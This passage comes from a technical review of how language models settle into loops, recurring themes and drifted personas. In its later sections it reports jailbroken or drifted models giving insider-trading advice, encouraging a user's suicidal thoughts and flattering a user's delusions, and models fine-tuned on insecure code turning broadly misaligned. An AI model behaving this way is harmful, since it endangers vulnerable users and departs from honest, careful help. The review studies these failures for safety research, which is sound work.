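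Getting rid of exact loops wasn't enough to make the text coherent. Above a temperature of about 0.43, fewer than half of GPT-2's continuations ended in exact loops, but loops and other repetitive text together still made up more than half of them until about 0.67. The criteria measure repetition and surprise, so a text can pass both and still make no sense.

A small reasoning model, Qwen3-0.6B, showed a similar range on 18 math problems with a limit of 1,024 tokens. It reached the answer in 28% of runs at a temperature of 0.2, 61% at 0.6 (the developer's recommended setting) and 22% at 1.0. With so few problems, the difference between 0.2 and 0.6 could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

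None of these runs contained an exact loop. At 0.2, the model kept returning to the same step of the problem in slightly different words, and 13 of the 18 runs used up their token limit. A detector of repeated phrases could miss this failure. The escape formula doesn't cover it either, because there is no fixed sequence of tokens to leave.

### Tipping without noise

The escape law explains how sampling gets a model out of a loop, but not how a model gets into one when it always picks the most likely token. Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, propose an explanation for such sudden changes, including changes to harmful or misleading text. They treat tokens as units that interact like the spins in a magnet, and these interactions move the model's state as it passes through the layers. Tipping occurs when this state first crosses the boundary between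 two competing "output basins". Irregularities in attention determine whether the state moves toward the boundary, away from it or along it.

The number of layers matters in this account. Suppose the state starts 1 unit from the boundary and moves 0.04 units closer in each layer. It would cross in layer 25, so a 24-layer model would keep its original output and a 32-layer model would tip. Because no noise is involved, the same prompt would tip the 32-layer model every time.

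Huo and Johnson simplify the model to a few basins and derive a threshold for tipping. They report good agreement with its coarse-grained predictions across several model families, and argue that many such failures are therefore a foreseeable engineering risk.

If they are right, a model can change its output suddenly without random noise or chaos. The change could still look unpredictable from outside, as it does when a hidden disturbance flips a token in Jaca and colleagues' runs.

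But a boundary between outputs does not show that attractors lie on either side. Any deterministic model divides its possible inputs by the output they lead to, whether or not anything pulls its activations back after a disturbance. To test whether these regions are basins of attraction, researchers could push the activations toward the boundary in a middle layer and check whether they return before the last layer. Jaca and colleagues saw disturbances shrink in the last layers, which is compatible with such a return, but their disturbances pointed in random directions, not toward a boundary.

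## Do conversations settle into stable patterns?

When a language model keeps working from its own output, the text often settles into a recognizable pattern. For example, a text that is paraphrased repeatedly tends to end up alternating between two versions, and conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 often turn to spiritual themes. In both cases, the state is text, either the latest paraphrase or the conversation so far. It is less clear whether the text would return to its pattern after a disturbance.

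### Paraphrases that alternate

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. The new versions came to resemble the ones from two rounds earlier. In one sentence about the filibuster, GPT-4o-mini wrote "safeguard" in round 7, "protection" in round 8 and "safeguard" again in round 9.

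To measure this, they used the edit distance d, which is roughly the share of characters that must change to turn one text into another. If Tᵢ is the text after round i and M is the number of rounds, the score is

τ = 1 − (1/(M − 2)) Σ d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂), summed from i = 3 to M

On English sentences, τ was 0.60 for Llama-3-70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. Versions two rounds apart were more alike than consecutive ones, which is better evidence of a two-step cycle than a high τ alone, since a model that stopped changing the text would have a τ of 1.

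The task may explain why the cycle has two steps. A paraphrase has to differ from its source, so the model can't keep repeating one version, and the shortest possible cycle is two steps. The model can return to the first version because if B is a good paraphrase of A, A is usually a good paraphrase of B. When Wang and colleagues also showed the model the previous version and asked for something different from both, the cycle grew to three steps. Translating back and forth between two languages scored 0.87, but that task requires the model to alternate.

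The cycle persisted when Wang and colleagues picked one of four prompts at random each round, alternated among four models, or raised the temperature, although very high temperatures produced nonsense. It also persisted when they edited 5% of the text after every round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered τ only from 0.77 to 0.73, while random insertions and deletions lowered it to 0.66 and swapping words lowered it to 0.62.

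These tests show that the alternation is robust, but not that the text returns to the same two versions. Suppose a model only swaps the words "big" and "large". Every text containing one of them is in a two-step cycle, and changing some other word moves it permanently to a different cycle. τ would stay high even though the text never returns to its original pair of versions. The real loops differ from this example because their versions became more predictable and less varied over the rounds. To test for an attractor, one could change the text once and check whether the original pair returns.

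The selection procedure also helped stabilize the cycle. In each round, Wang and colleagues generated ten candidates and kept the most probable one, which removes much of the noise. When they picked a candidate at random instead, the cycle weakened with little loss of meaning.

### The "spiritual bliss" pattern

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes conversations between two copies of the model, known as self-play. The copies received a minimal prompt, such as one telling them that they had complete freedom. In 90 to 100% of the conversations, they soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. They then moved on to profuse gratitude and spiritual or poetic language. By 30 turns, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emojis or empty messages.

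The pattern is a shared theme, but the texts varied a lot. In 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, about 96 times on average. A spiral emoji appeared in only 16.5% of the transcripts, and about nine-tenths of its uses were in a single one, which contained it 2,725 times. That conversation resembles a repetition loop, while others ended in near silence.

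Anthropic calls the pattern an attractor state and reports that it emerged without intentional training. It also appeared in automated alignment tests that gave the model another task, sometimes in a harmful role. About 13% of those interactions reached the spiritual state within 50 turns. This suggests that many starting points lead there, but it doesn't show that a conversation would return after an interruption. To test that, one could interrupt a blissful conversation with a practical request and see what the copies discuss after answering it.

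One explanation is what Jake Eaton called "some sort of feedback loop" when interviewing two Anthropic researchers, Bowman and Fish, in *Claude Finds God* (2025). If each reply contained 20% more of a theme than the message before it, a theme that started at 1% of the text would fill almost all of it in about 25 turns. Ordinary conversation would then be unstable, because small leanings grow, but the final state might be very stable, because the theme could hardly grow further.

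Requiring the conversation to continue may matter as much, since two models that have said goodbye but must keep replying have little new to respond to. When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns on average. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but typically stopped before the spiritual stage.

The pattern also varies between models. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of results from a later Anthropic system card, lists the most common topic in 200 such conversations per model. Consciousness was the most common topic for Sonnet 4 (about 72%) and Opus 4 (about 35%). These figures are lower than the 90 to 100% above, probably because a conversation can mention consciousness without being mainly about it. The most common topic was "performativity" for Opus 4.6 (about 46%) and the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5 (about 50%).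 So whatever produces the spiritual state is not common to all models, or even to all Claude models.

### Separate endpoints in debates

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for such patterns in models from different companies. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one model supporting a statement and the other opposing it. Seven models debated copies of themselves and one another, while Claude Opus 4.5 debated only copies of itself, in shorter debates.

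They converted each message into a text embedding, a vector of 384 numbers that places similar texts close together, and subtracted the average for its topic. In self-play, the debates started in a shared region and moved apart, so that each model's final messages formed their own cluster. For model A, let W(A) be the average squared distance of its final messages from their center, and let d²(A, B) be the average squared distance between a final message of A and one of B. The basin separation score is

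S(A) = min d²(A, B) / W(A)

where the minimum is over all other models B. Scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping take a score above 1 to mean that a model's cluster is separate from its nearest neighbor.

But every score is above 1 by construction. If D is the distance between the two centers, then d²(A, B) = W(A) + W(B) + D², and so

S(A) = 1 + (W(B) + D²) / W(A)

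with B the nearest model. Two models with identical clusters would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. For Nemotron, D² is at most half of W(A), so the nearest model's center is within about 0.71 of Nemotron's own typical spread. The clusters could still be distinct, because clouds of points in 384 dimensions can have nearby centers and yet be easy to tell apart. Checking how often a classifier can name the model from its final message would be a clearer test.

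The controls are better evidence for the clusters than the score is. When Ko and Geiping replaced the opposing roles with two neutral discussants, the models still moved into separate regions. When they repeated some debates with three random seeds, the endpoints were similar. The clusters are therefore unlikely to come only from the assigned roles or from chance.

These controls don't distinguish an attractor from a recognizable style. A writer who always uses short sentences will produce similar final paragraphs on every topic, whether or not anything pulls the writing back after a disturbance. A fixed style could also produce the gradual separation, if it only became visible as the influence of the shared opening faded. A useful control would have each model write 20 messages in response to the opening alone, without seeing its earlier messages. If these also formed separate clusters,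 the conversation would not be needed to explain the clusters.

Debates between different models are the closest thing to a disturbance. Ko and Geiping drew a line from a model's final message in self-play to its partner's final message in self-play, then measured how far along that line the model's final message fell when the two debated each other. This "pull" is 0 if the model did not move toward its partner and 1 if it moved all the way. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average pull, 0.266, and GPT-4.1 nano had the highest, 0.665. Haiku also pulled all five of its partners more than they pulled it, though the difference was slight with Qwen 3.5.

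Random variation alone would produce some pull. Suppose the partner has no influence at all. If a model's message in self-play happened to land unusually far from the partner's, its next message will probably be closer, simply because it is less extreme. If final messages vary with variance σ² around each model's average position, and D is now the distance between the two averages for that topic, the expected pull is about

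σ² / (D² + 2σ²)

This is 0.25 when D² = 2σ² and approaches 0.5 as the averages coincide. So Haiku's 0.266 could arise without any influence, while nano's 0.665 is too high to explain this way unless its messages vary more than its partners'. Computing the pull between two self-play runs of the same model would give the right baseline. The difference in pull between two partners is more reliable because equal random variation cancels out.

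Ko and Geiping also found that final messages were on average 23.6% closer together when two models debated each other than when each debated itself. The change ranged from 68% closer for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to 1.3% farther apart for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash. Some of the closeness may be only because messages in the same debate discuss the same details.

Another language model rated the messages for traits such as flattery and rebuttal. In self-play, Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than other models did (0.331 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.116 for Qwen 3.5). Its partners also began to do so more. This was also Haiku's favorite topic in Anthropic's open-ended conversations, so the tendency holds across two quite different setups. Similar style did not always mean agreement, since Grok still strongly supported its assigned position even where its messages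 grew similar to its opponent's.

### Disturbing a loop on purpose

Kaplanski's loops with gpt-4o-mini included deliberate disturbances. In the main experiment, Kaplanski added each new passage to the context and, at step 15 of 30, replaced the model's own passage with text from a late stage of another run, so the replacement looked like something the model might have written.

Each disturbed run was paired with an undisturbed run that had the same starting text. At every step, Kaplanski embedded the last 4,000 characters of the context and assigned the embedding to one of 12 clusters. Raw switching is the share of disturbed runs that ended in a different cluster from their paired runs. Net switching is raw switching minus the stochastic floor, which is the share of undisturbed pairs that also ended in different clusters (34.7%).

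| Foreign text (tokens) | Raw switching | Net switching (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.5% | 6.8 |
| 50 | 51.0% | 16.3 |
| 80 | 57.5% | 22.8 |
| 200 | 62.0% | 27.3 |
| 400 | 67.0% | 32.3 |

The half-effect dose, at which raw switching reaches 50%, is about 40 tokens of foreign text, but this estimate is uncertain. Three methods gave 36, 41 and 52 tokens, and the uncertainty interval for the last ran from 8.5 to 242 because the starting texts came from only five families of prompts. At the half-effect dose, about 35 of the 50 percentage points would have occurred without any foreign text, so the foreign text added only about 15.

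Raw switching leveled off near 67%. Kaplanski suggests that this is because many runs resist the disturbance, but the ceiling could also arise because two unrelated runs sometimes end in the same cluster by chance. If runs were spread evenly over three clusters, for example, unrelated runs would end in different clusters only 67% of the time. Comparing the endings of runs from unrelated starting texts would show how high raw switching could go.

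The content of the foreign text mattered as well as its length. In a smaller experiment with 50 runs per condition, the raw switching rate was 54% with text from another run, 24% with an off-topic paragraph and 18% with random words. The last two rates are below the 34.7% floor from the main experiment, so a floor from one experiment can't be applied to another. The floor depends on the runs and on how the researcher divides them into clusters.

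Raw switching is based only on how runs end, so it also counts runs that separated from their twins long after the disturbance. Kaplanski's stricter measure, lasting escape, counts a run only if it changes clusters when the foreign text arrives and is still outside its starting cluster at the end. By then the model has written more than 8,000 new characters, so the part Kaplanski measures no longer contains the foreign text, and a lasting escape reflects a change in the model's own writing.

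At a dose of 400 tokens, Kaplanski's rate of lasting escape was about 36% with memory clipped to 12,000 characters and 53% with the full history. The rate with the full history reached 75 to 80% at larger doses, but Kaplanski did not test those doses with clipped memory.

Even that comparison is doubtful. By Kaplanski's counts for clipped memory, 69 of 200 runs (34.5%) changed clusters when 400 tokens arrived, and 13 of those later returned, leaving 56 lasting escapes, or 28% of all runs. With the full history, 68% of runs changed clusters on arrival, about twice as many. Yet the context was only about 11,600 characters long at that point, so the clipping had not removed anything. Among the runs that changed clusters, 81% stayed away with clipped memory and 78% with the full history. The gap in how many runs changed clusters may therefore come from how the two experiments divided texts into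 clusters rather than from memory.

Whether a run counts as escaping also depends on how the texts are clustered. A method based on density produced only about two clusters from these loops instead of 12. According to another language model's analysis, the 12 clusters differed mainly in register, such as sentimental narrative, policy writing or technical tutorial. A run that "escapes" may therefore have changed only its tone, much as the debate clusters may reflect style.

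### When the update rule does the work

Two other loops, which kept no earlier text, seemed far more fragile. In one, the model paraphrased its latest output, and in the other it summarized and then negated it. Foreign text caused raw switching rates of 94 to 100%, and even random words were enough to cause switching.

The rule for updating the context explains most of this. In these loops, the model's output at one step becomes the entire input at the next. Kaplanski replaced the output with foreign text, so the model went on to paraphrase that text, and its own earlier output was no longer in the input. The loop would have ended up somewhere else even if the model had a strong tendency to return to its earlier pattern.

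Kaplanski separated the two effects by showing the model the foreign text for one step but keeping the model's own output as the next input. The table compares the two methods.

| Loop | Foreign text (tokens) | Switching when foreign text replaces the output | Switching when the model sees it once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue, keeping earlier text | 80 | 54% | 40% |
| Continue, keeping earlier text | 200 | 70% | 36% |
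| Paraphrase, keeping only the latest output | 80 | 92% | 32% |
| Paraphrase, keeping only the latest output | 200 | 98% | 18% |
| Summarize and negate, keeping only the latest output | 80 | 90% | 18% |
| Summarize and negate, keeping only the latest output | 200 | 92% | 12% |

Switching fell by 60 to 80 percentage points in the loops that kept only the latest output. These figures are raw rates, so the remaining switching may include ordinary random divergence. In the loop that kept earlier text, the rate after a single exposure was 36 to 40%, close to the floor in the main experiment, so seeing the text once may have had little effect.

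This is also the closest thing to the missing return test for the paraphrase loop. After a single exposure to foreign text, 68 to 82% of runs ended in the same cluster as matching runs without the exposure. The runs may have returned to an attractor, or the foreign text may have had too little effect to move them away in the first place. Telling these apart would require measuring how far the first output after the exposure had moved.

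The same problem can arise in agents that replace their history with a summary. If foreign text gets into the summary and the original instructions drop out, the agent can stray from its original task even though the model follows its input faithfully. Making the model more resistant to persuasion would not restore the missing instructions.

### Is it harder to leave than to enter?

In a dialogue between a simulated curious user and a helpful agent, later disturbances had less effect. Kaplanski found that 80 tokens of off-topic text caused 78% raw switching when inserted at step 15, but 52% at step 25. Kaplanski interprets this as a basin that hardens over time. The decline may also reflect that the later runs had only a few steps left to drift apart, although the loop that continued a text showed no such decline.

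A mode that is harder to leave than to enter would be a case of hysteresis. Kelly, in *Compression, Dynamics, and Control in Large Language Models* (2026), proposes measuring this with an asymmetry coefficient:

A = resistance to leaving a mode / resistance to entering it

A value above 1 would mean that leaving is harder than entering. The value depends on where resistance is measured from. In the double well, an input of 0.385 moves the particle into the right valley and an input of −0.385 moves it out. If both resistances are measured from zero input, A is 1, even though the system has hysteresis. But if the resistance to leaving is measured from the input at which the particle entered, it is 0.77, and A is 2.

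A model's preferences can also change the coefficient A. If the surface has a constant tilt of 0.1 to the right, entering the right-hand valley takes an extra input of 0.285, while leaving it takes 0.485 in the other direction. Measured from zero extra input, A is 1.7 for the right-hand valley and about 0.6 for the left-hand one. Testing only one direction could therefore make a preference for one answer look like a general difficulty in changing course.

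Kelly's paper is a proposal and contains no measurements. It cites studies that count how many turns of pressure a model withstands before changing its stance, but these measure only how hard it is to move the model from that stance. It also cites a mathematical equivalence between attention and a modern version of Hopfield networks, which have attractors. As Kelly acknowledges, that result applies to a single pass through the model, so it doesn't show that conversations have attractors.

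*Layered Mutability* came closer to a direct test by restoring an agent's old description, but it did not compare how much input each change required. Kaplanski measured the required input but disturbed each run only once and never tried to return it to its earlier state.

Combining the two designs would give a direct test of hysteresis. A researcher could use foreign text to move a run from a narrative style to a tutorial style, let it settle, and then find the dose of narrative text that moves it back. Repeating the test in the opposite direction would distinguish hysteresis from a preference for one of the styles. If the full history stays in context, the original narrative passages might make the return easier, so the researcher would also need to repeat the test with those passages removed.

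## Why do models drift from their default persona?

The user's messages seem to be the main reason a chat model drifts from its default persona, usually a helpful assistant. It is less clear whether a model that has drifted tends to stay away from that persona or returns to it with the next ordinary question. Most of this work defines the model's state as its activations averaged over one reply.

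### A map of characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) located the default persona among hundreds of others in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used 275 roles, such as editor, jester, ghost and hive, and five system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation) for each role. Under every prompt, the models answered the same 240 questions (such as how they view people who take credit for others' work), for a total of 1,200 answers per role.

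Another language model judged whether each answer played the role fully, played it while still identifying as an AI, or didn't play it at all. Lu and colleagues dropped the answers that didn't play the role. They averaged the activations at a middle layer over all the tokens of the remaining answers, separately for full and partial role-play, and called each average a role vector. A role could have up to two of these vectors, and each model had 377 to 463 in total.

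They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Covering 70% of the variation among roles took 4 directions in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The first direction was nearly the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and leviathans lie towards one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants towards the other. The default persona lies only 3% of the way in from the consultants' end, but well inside the range on the next nine directions.

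The Assistant Axis itself comes from a simple subtraction:

axis = average activation as the default assistant − average of the fully played role vectors

Suppose activations had two numbers, with an average of (3, 1) for the default assistant and (1, 1) for the roles. The axis is the difference between these averages, (2, 0), so only the first number affects a reply's position along it. A reply at (1.5, 4) lies a quarter of the way from the average role to the default. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and most of their variation has little to do with character. In ordinary chat replies, all the persona directions together explained 19 to 34% of the variance.

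The axis affects behavior. When Lu and colleagues steered the models away from the assistant end, the models took on assigned roles more fully and made up names, birthplaces and years of work experience. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, poetic prose whatever the prompt, similar to what Claude writes in the late stages of conversations with itself.

### What exists before assistant training

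Much of this map is already present in base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis on the base version of Gemma, feeding it answers written by the assistant-trained version. The first direction had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the original, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Both versions read the same text, which probably accounts for some of the match.

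A second experiment, which doesn't have this problem, steered two base models along the axis and had them complete openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the assistant end produced more speakers who were therapists or consultants and fewer with a religious purpose. So the assistant character seems to build on helpful human characters that the model had already learned from its training text. The other characters remain available after assistant training, which is why drift is possible. Ko and Geiping cite a related argument by the writer nostalgebraist that developers never fully specified the assistant and that the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training text.

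### Which conversations move the model

To study drift, Lu and colleagues had another language model play the user in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion about AI. For each kind, they invented five users with 20 topics each, which gave 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. The model under test had no system prompt. They repeated the experiment with three different models playing the user.

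In coding and writing conversations, the models drifted only slightly and stayed within the normal range of the default persona. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they moved far towards the other end of the axis. This happened with all three tested models and all three simulated users.

Low positions were associated with messages in which users pressed the model to reflect on its own nature, asked what its experience felt like, requested writing in a specific voice or disclosed emotional distress. High positions were associated with requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits. Users therefore asked for some of this movement. For example, a model that writes a rough, ironic monologue on request has left the assistant's usual tone without failing.

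Some of the drift is harmful, though. In one simulated conversation, Qwen first hedged about its consciousness but later assured the user, whose family was worried, that they were "a pioneer of the new kind of mind." In another, Llama eventually encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. When Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages while keeping the models' activations within their normal range on the axis, the models did not give the harmful replies.

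They also tested the link between position and harm on a larger scale. The model first answered a harmless question while playing one of the 275 roles, then received one of 440 harmful requests. The further its first reply was from the default, the more often its second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Position therefore accounts for 15 to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. The role also matters, since an angel and a demon are about equally far from the default but the demon gives more harmful answers. Because the researchers assigned these roles, the correlation is weak evidence about models that drift away from the default gradually.

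### Following the latest message, or sliding?

A model could end up far from its default persona in two quite different ways. Let p(t) be its distance from the default in reply t, and m(t) the push from the user's latest message. A simple description is

p(t) = a·p(t−1) + m(t) + noise

where a is the share of the previous distance that carries over. At a = 1 the surface is flat: nothing pulls the model back, so every push stays and the model slides. At a = 0 nothing carries over, and the model is wherever the latest message puts it.

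Lu and colleagues used text embeddings of 15,000 user messages to predict the position of the model's next reply on the axis and, in a second regression, the change in position since the previous reply. The embeddings predicted position well, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.53 to 0.77, but predicted the change poorly, with an R² of 0.10. The researchers conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where the model was before.

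The results look more like those of a state that follows its input than of one that moves on a flat surface. On a flat surface, each message's push would add to all the earlier ones, so the latest message should predict the change in position better than the position itself. After ten unrelated messages of equal strength, the last one would account for no more than a tenth of the variation in position.

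With a = 0, the current message predicts the position, but the change in position also depends on the previous message, which the regression leaves out. If messages explain 65% of the variation in position and consecutive messages are unrelated, each message explains about 32% of the variation in change. This figure is lower in real conversations, where neighboring messages resemble each other, and it falls to 10% if their effects on position correlate at 0.56.

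But neither regression includes the model's previous position, so neither measures a. A steady drift can give the same two results. Suppose two of the four topics leave the model where it is, and the other two move it one unit further from the default every turn for 15 turns, whatever the individual messages contain. Suppose also that the measurements have a little noise, with a variance of 1.1. The latest message then has no special influence, but because it identifies the topic, it still explains 61% of the variation in position and 10% of the variation in change.

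*White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI* reports that in conversations between Gemma 2 27B and neutral simulated users, the topic alone explained 53 to 64% of the variation in the model's measured traits.

The simulated users complicate this further because they wrote each message after reading the model's last reply. If the model has become intimate or mystical, the user is likely to reply in the same way. The message then reflects the model's current position, so it would predict the next position even if it had no effect on the model. Lu and colleagues mention this dependence.

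Adding the previous position to the regression alongside the message would be an easy improvement, since the transcripts already contain both. An even better test would keep the latest message fixed and vary only the history. By the standard Simhi and colleagues apply to refusals, a model without carryover would then be outside the default range equally often whether or not its previous reply was outside it.

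### What a loose tether would mean

Lu and colleagues conclude more broadly that assistant training "only loosely tethers" models to the persona. In the equation, a steady push m eventually moves the model to a distance of m/(1 − a). A distance of 1 can come from a weak push on a loosely tethered model (m = 0.1, a = 0.9) or a strong push on a firmly tethered one (m = 1, a = 0). The loosely tethered model needs about seven turns to cover half the distance and another seven to get halfway back once the pushing stops. The firmly tethered model covers the full distance in one reply and returns in one reply once the pushing stops.

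A loosely tethered model and a firmly tethered one drift equally far, so we can't tell from the size of the drift which description is right. The speed of the drift is more informative. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, describes the models as steadily drifting away in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. This fits the loose tether, but it also fits the firm one if the simulated users became more insistent from turn to turn, as people working through a painful subject often do.

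In coding conversations, the models stayed within their default persona's range for up to 15 turns. This rules out one version of the loose tether, in which random sampling alone is enough to carry a model out of a shallow basin. If that were so, models would eventually drift in every kind of conversation. At least over conversations of this length, particular messages cause the drift, rather than sampling noise in general.

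### When the user cannot react

When the user's messages are scripted in advance, the model's replies can't affect what the user says next. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) generated 100 scripts of 100 user messages each and replayed them word for word to three models. The models had either no persona instruction or a system prompt telling them to be sarcastic or cold. A language model rated every reply on seven-point scales for qualities such as harm, rudeness and warmth. The table gives the average distance between the replies with and without the persona instruction.

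| Model | Sarcastic, early turns | Sarcastic, late turns | Cold, early turns | Cold, late turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 | 1.16 | 2.71 | 1.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.84 | 1.12 | 2.61 | 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 | 3.65 | 2.97 | 2.51 |

Here the models drifted towards their default persona. A pull from the default would explain this, but so would an instruction that gradually loses its effect. The persona instruction is a few sentences at the start of a conversation that keeps growing. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews earlier work that found significant drift from assigned instructions within eight rounds, possibly because the model pays less and less attention to the system prompt. If the instruction's effect weakens, a model that follows its input will end up behaving as it would with the user's messages alone, even if nothing pulls it back to the default.

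Two results fit this explanation. The sarcastic persona faded more than twice as fast in conversations about finance, medicine and mental health as in conversations about entertainment, which suggests that the messages were drawing the model towards a kinder tone. Gemini, which barely drifted from its sarcastic persona, also adopted a deliberately harmful one in all 100 trials, while GPT-4o-mini refused or overrode it in all 100. Gemini may give more weight to the system prompt.

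Reani and colleagues also used a sliding window to manage the long conversations, so the models' early replies, which would have reinforced the assigned style, probably dropped out of the context. Repeating the persona instruction before every message would help distinguish between the explanations. If the models still drifted back when the instruction's strength was held constant, a pull toward the default persona would be a more likely cause.

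*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reports further evidence from a long-running agent assigned the persona "Paul". The setup that normally ties the persona to the agent had failed, and the conversation history, which still represented Paul, wasn't enough to keep the model in character. After an ordinary greeting, the agent spoke of Paul as somebody else and denied that it could reach the user through Discord, a chat service.

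In *White-Box Monitoring*, Gemma talked with simulated users who had been assigned styles such as ironic or diplomatic. Across 2,940 conversations, it took on the user's style without being told to. The researchers chose the styles before the conversations began, so the influence must have started with the user and not with Gemma. The experiment doesn't show how long Gemma would keep a style after the user was gone.

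*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence of a restoring force, though for task instructions rather than a persona. Models rewrote a passage under fixed rules for eight turns while the user pushed for a looser style. At each turn, the researchers measured the distance between the model's token probabilities and GPT-4.1's, then regressed the change in this distance on its current size. The slope was negative in all six fits, so large distances tended to shrink.

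The same pattern would appear if the distance took a new random value every turn, regardless of the previous one. A lower value would usually follow a high one, the slope would be −1 and the regression would explain half of the variation. For GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1-70B without reminders of the rules, the slopes were −0.96 and −1.05, and both regressions explained 49%. The slope equals a − 1 in the earlier equation, so a was close to 0 for these models. This is better evidence that the distance doesn't carry over between turns than that the models are slowly pulled back to the rules. One fit, for Llama-3.1-8B with reminders, had a slope of −2.44. Taken literally, it implies that the model overshoots by more each turn and never settles.

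### Giving a drifted model an ordinary task

The most direct test is to let a model drift and then ask it something practical. Lu and colleagues describe one such conversation, in which a jailbreak had Qwen play an information broker who helps with insider trading. Qwen's position on the axis dropped, and it gave unethical advice. Questions about the broker's background moved it further from the default range, while practical questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, moved it back. After Qwen had given several explanations, its position was in the default range again. When it was then asked for help with a fake passport, it refused in half of the reruns, although it had consistently answered the earlier harmful questions.

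Lu and colleagues take this as a sign of an "Assistant attractor". But a practical question itself pushes the model towards the assistant persona, like a tilt in the double well, so the model's return doesn't show that it would have come back without that push.

The conversation also suggests that earlier messages keep affecting Qwen, at least after an explicit instruction to play a criminal. If Qwen followed only the latest message, it would have returned to its default persona at the first practical question, but it needed several. Even with its activations back in the default range, it still complied half the time. The jailbreak was presumably still in its context, and the position on one axis evidently doesn't capture all of the jailbreak's influence.

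This was a single conversation, and it began with a jailbreak rather than gradual drift. A controlled version could add the same coding question to a few hundred therapy-like conversations at turn 15 and compare the replies with those in new conversations. If the replies match, each conversation could then get a mildly personal message that leaves the model in its default range in a new conversation. If the message moved the previously drifted models out of that range again, their history would still be affecting them.

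### Does fine-tuning make a different persona stable?

Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, changes a model's weights, so it can shift the model's character in every later conversation.

Researchers can track such shifts with persona vectors. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method starts from a description of a trait, such as flattery. The model produces some replies that show the trait and others that don't, and the persona vector is the difference between the average activations of the two groups. Adding the vector while the model runs strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens it. Researchers can also compare a model's position along the vector before and after fine-tuning to see whether training has changed its character.

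Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it behave harmfully in unrelated areas, which is called emergent misalignment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that they also did harmful things unrelated to code, such as praising dictators. Most of the effect disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the rate depends heavily on the questions, with 20% of answers misaligned on eight selected questions but 6% on a wider set of 48.

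Several studies link emergent misalignment to the model's persona. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found a "toxic persona" feature in the activations and showed that steering with it strengthens or weakens the misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that in four models, harmful fine-tuning amplified features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play and suppressed those for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity.

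Nadaf identified a small set of persona directions in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful training. These came from the difference in the model's activations on identical answers after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers in up to 45.4% of cases. Removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, which may be why it didn't become misaligned.

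These experiments support the idea that fine-tuning shifts a model towards a character it could already represent, but they don't show that the new character is stable. Even after harmful fine-tuning, most answers are usually normal. In the data attribution study, 17 to 35% of answers were misaligned.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, provide evidence against the idea that training on insecure code gives a model a new stable persona. They had four models answer a questionnaire about morality while playing 100 different personas, and asked each question ten times at a very low temperature. Consistency, measured as the inverse of how much the repeated answers vary, fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code, so the answers varied about four times as much as before. Training on secure code lowered it by 60%, so much of the instability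 comes from fine-tuning of any kind.

Models trained on insecure code were unstable in a different way. When answers varied after training on secure code, they mostly moved by one point on the six-point scale, but after training on insecure code they often moved by two or more. The average answers of the 100 personas also moved further apart, by 70% on the study's measure. A model switching between its assigned persona and one dominant villain could produce the larger jumps, but that should have made the personas more alike. Costa and Vicente interpret the results as a sign of damage to the model's ability to play any character steadily.

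In Nadaf's experiments, editing the weights after fine-tuning failed to remove the misalignment, and in one case about 97% of the persona signal re-formed in the directions that the edit had cleared. Nadaf also found that the training loss was about seven times as curved along these directions as along random ones, so the persona doesn't lie in a flat valley of the loss. This implies little about whether a conversation could bring the model back to its default persona.

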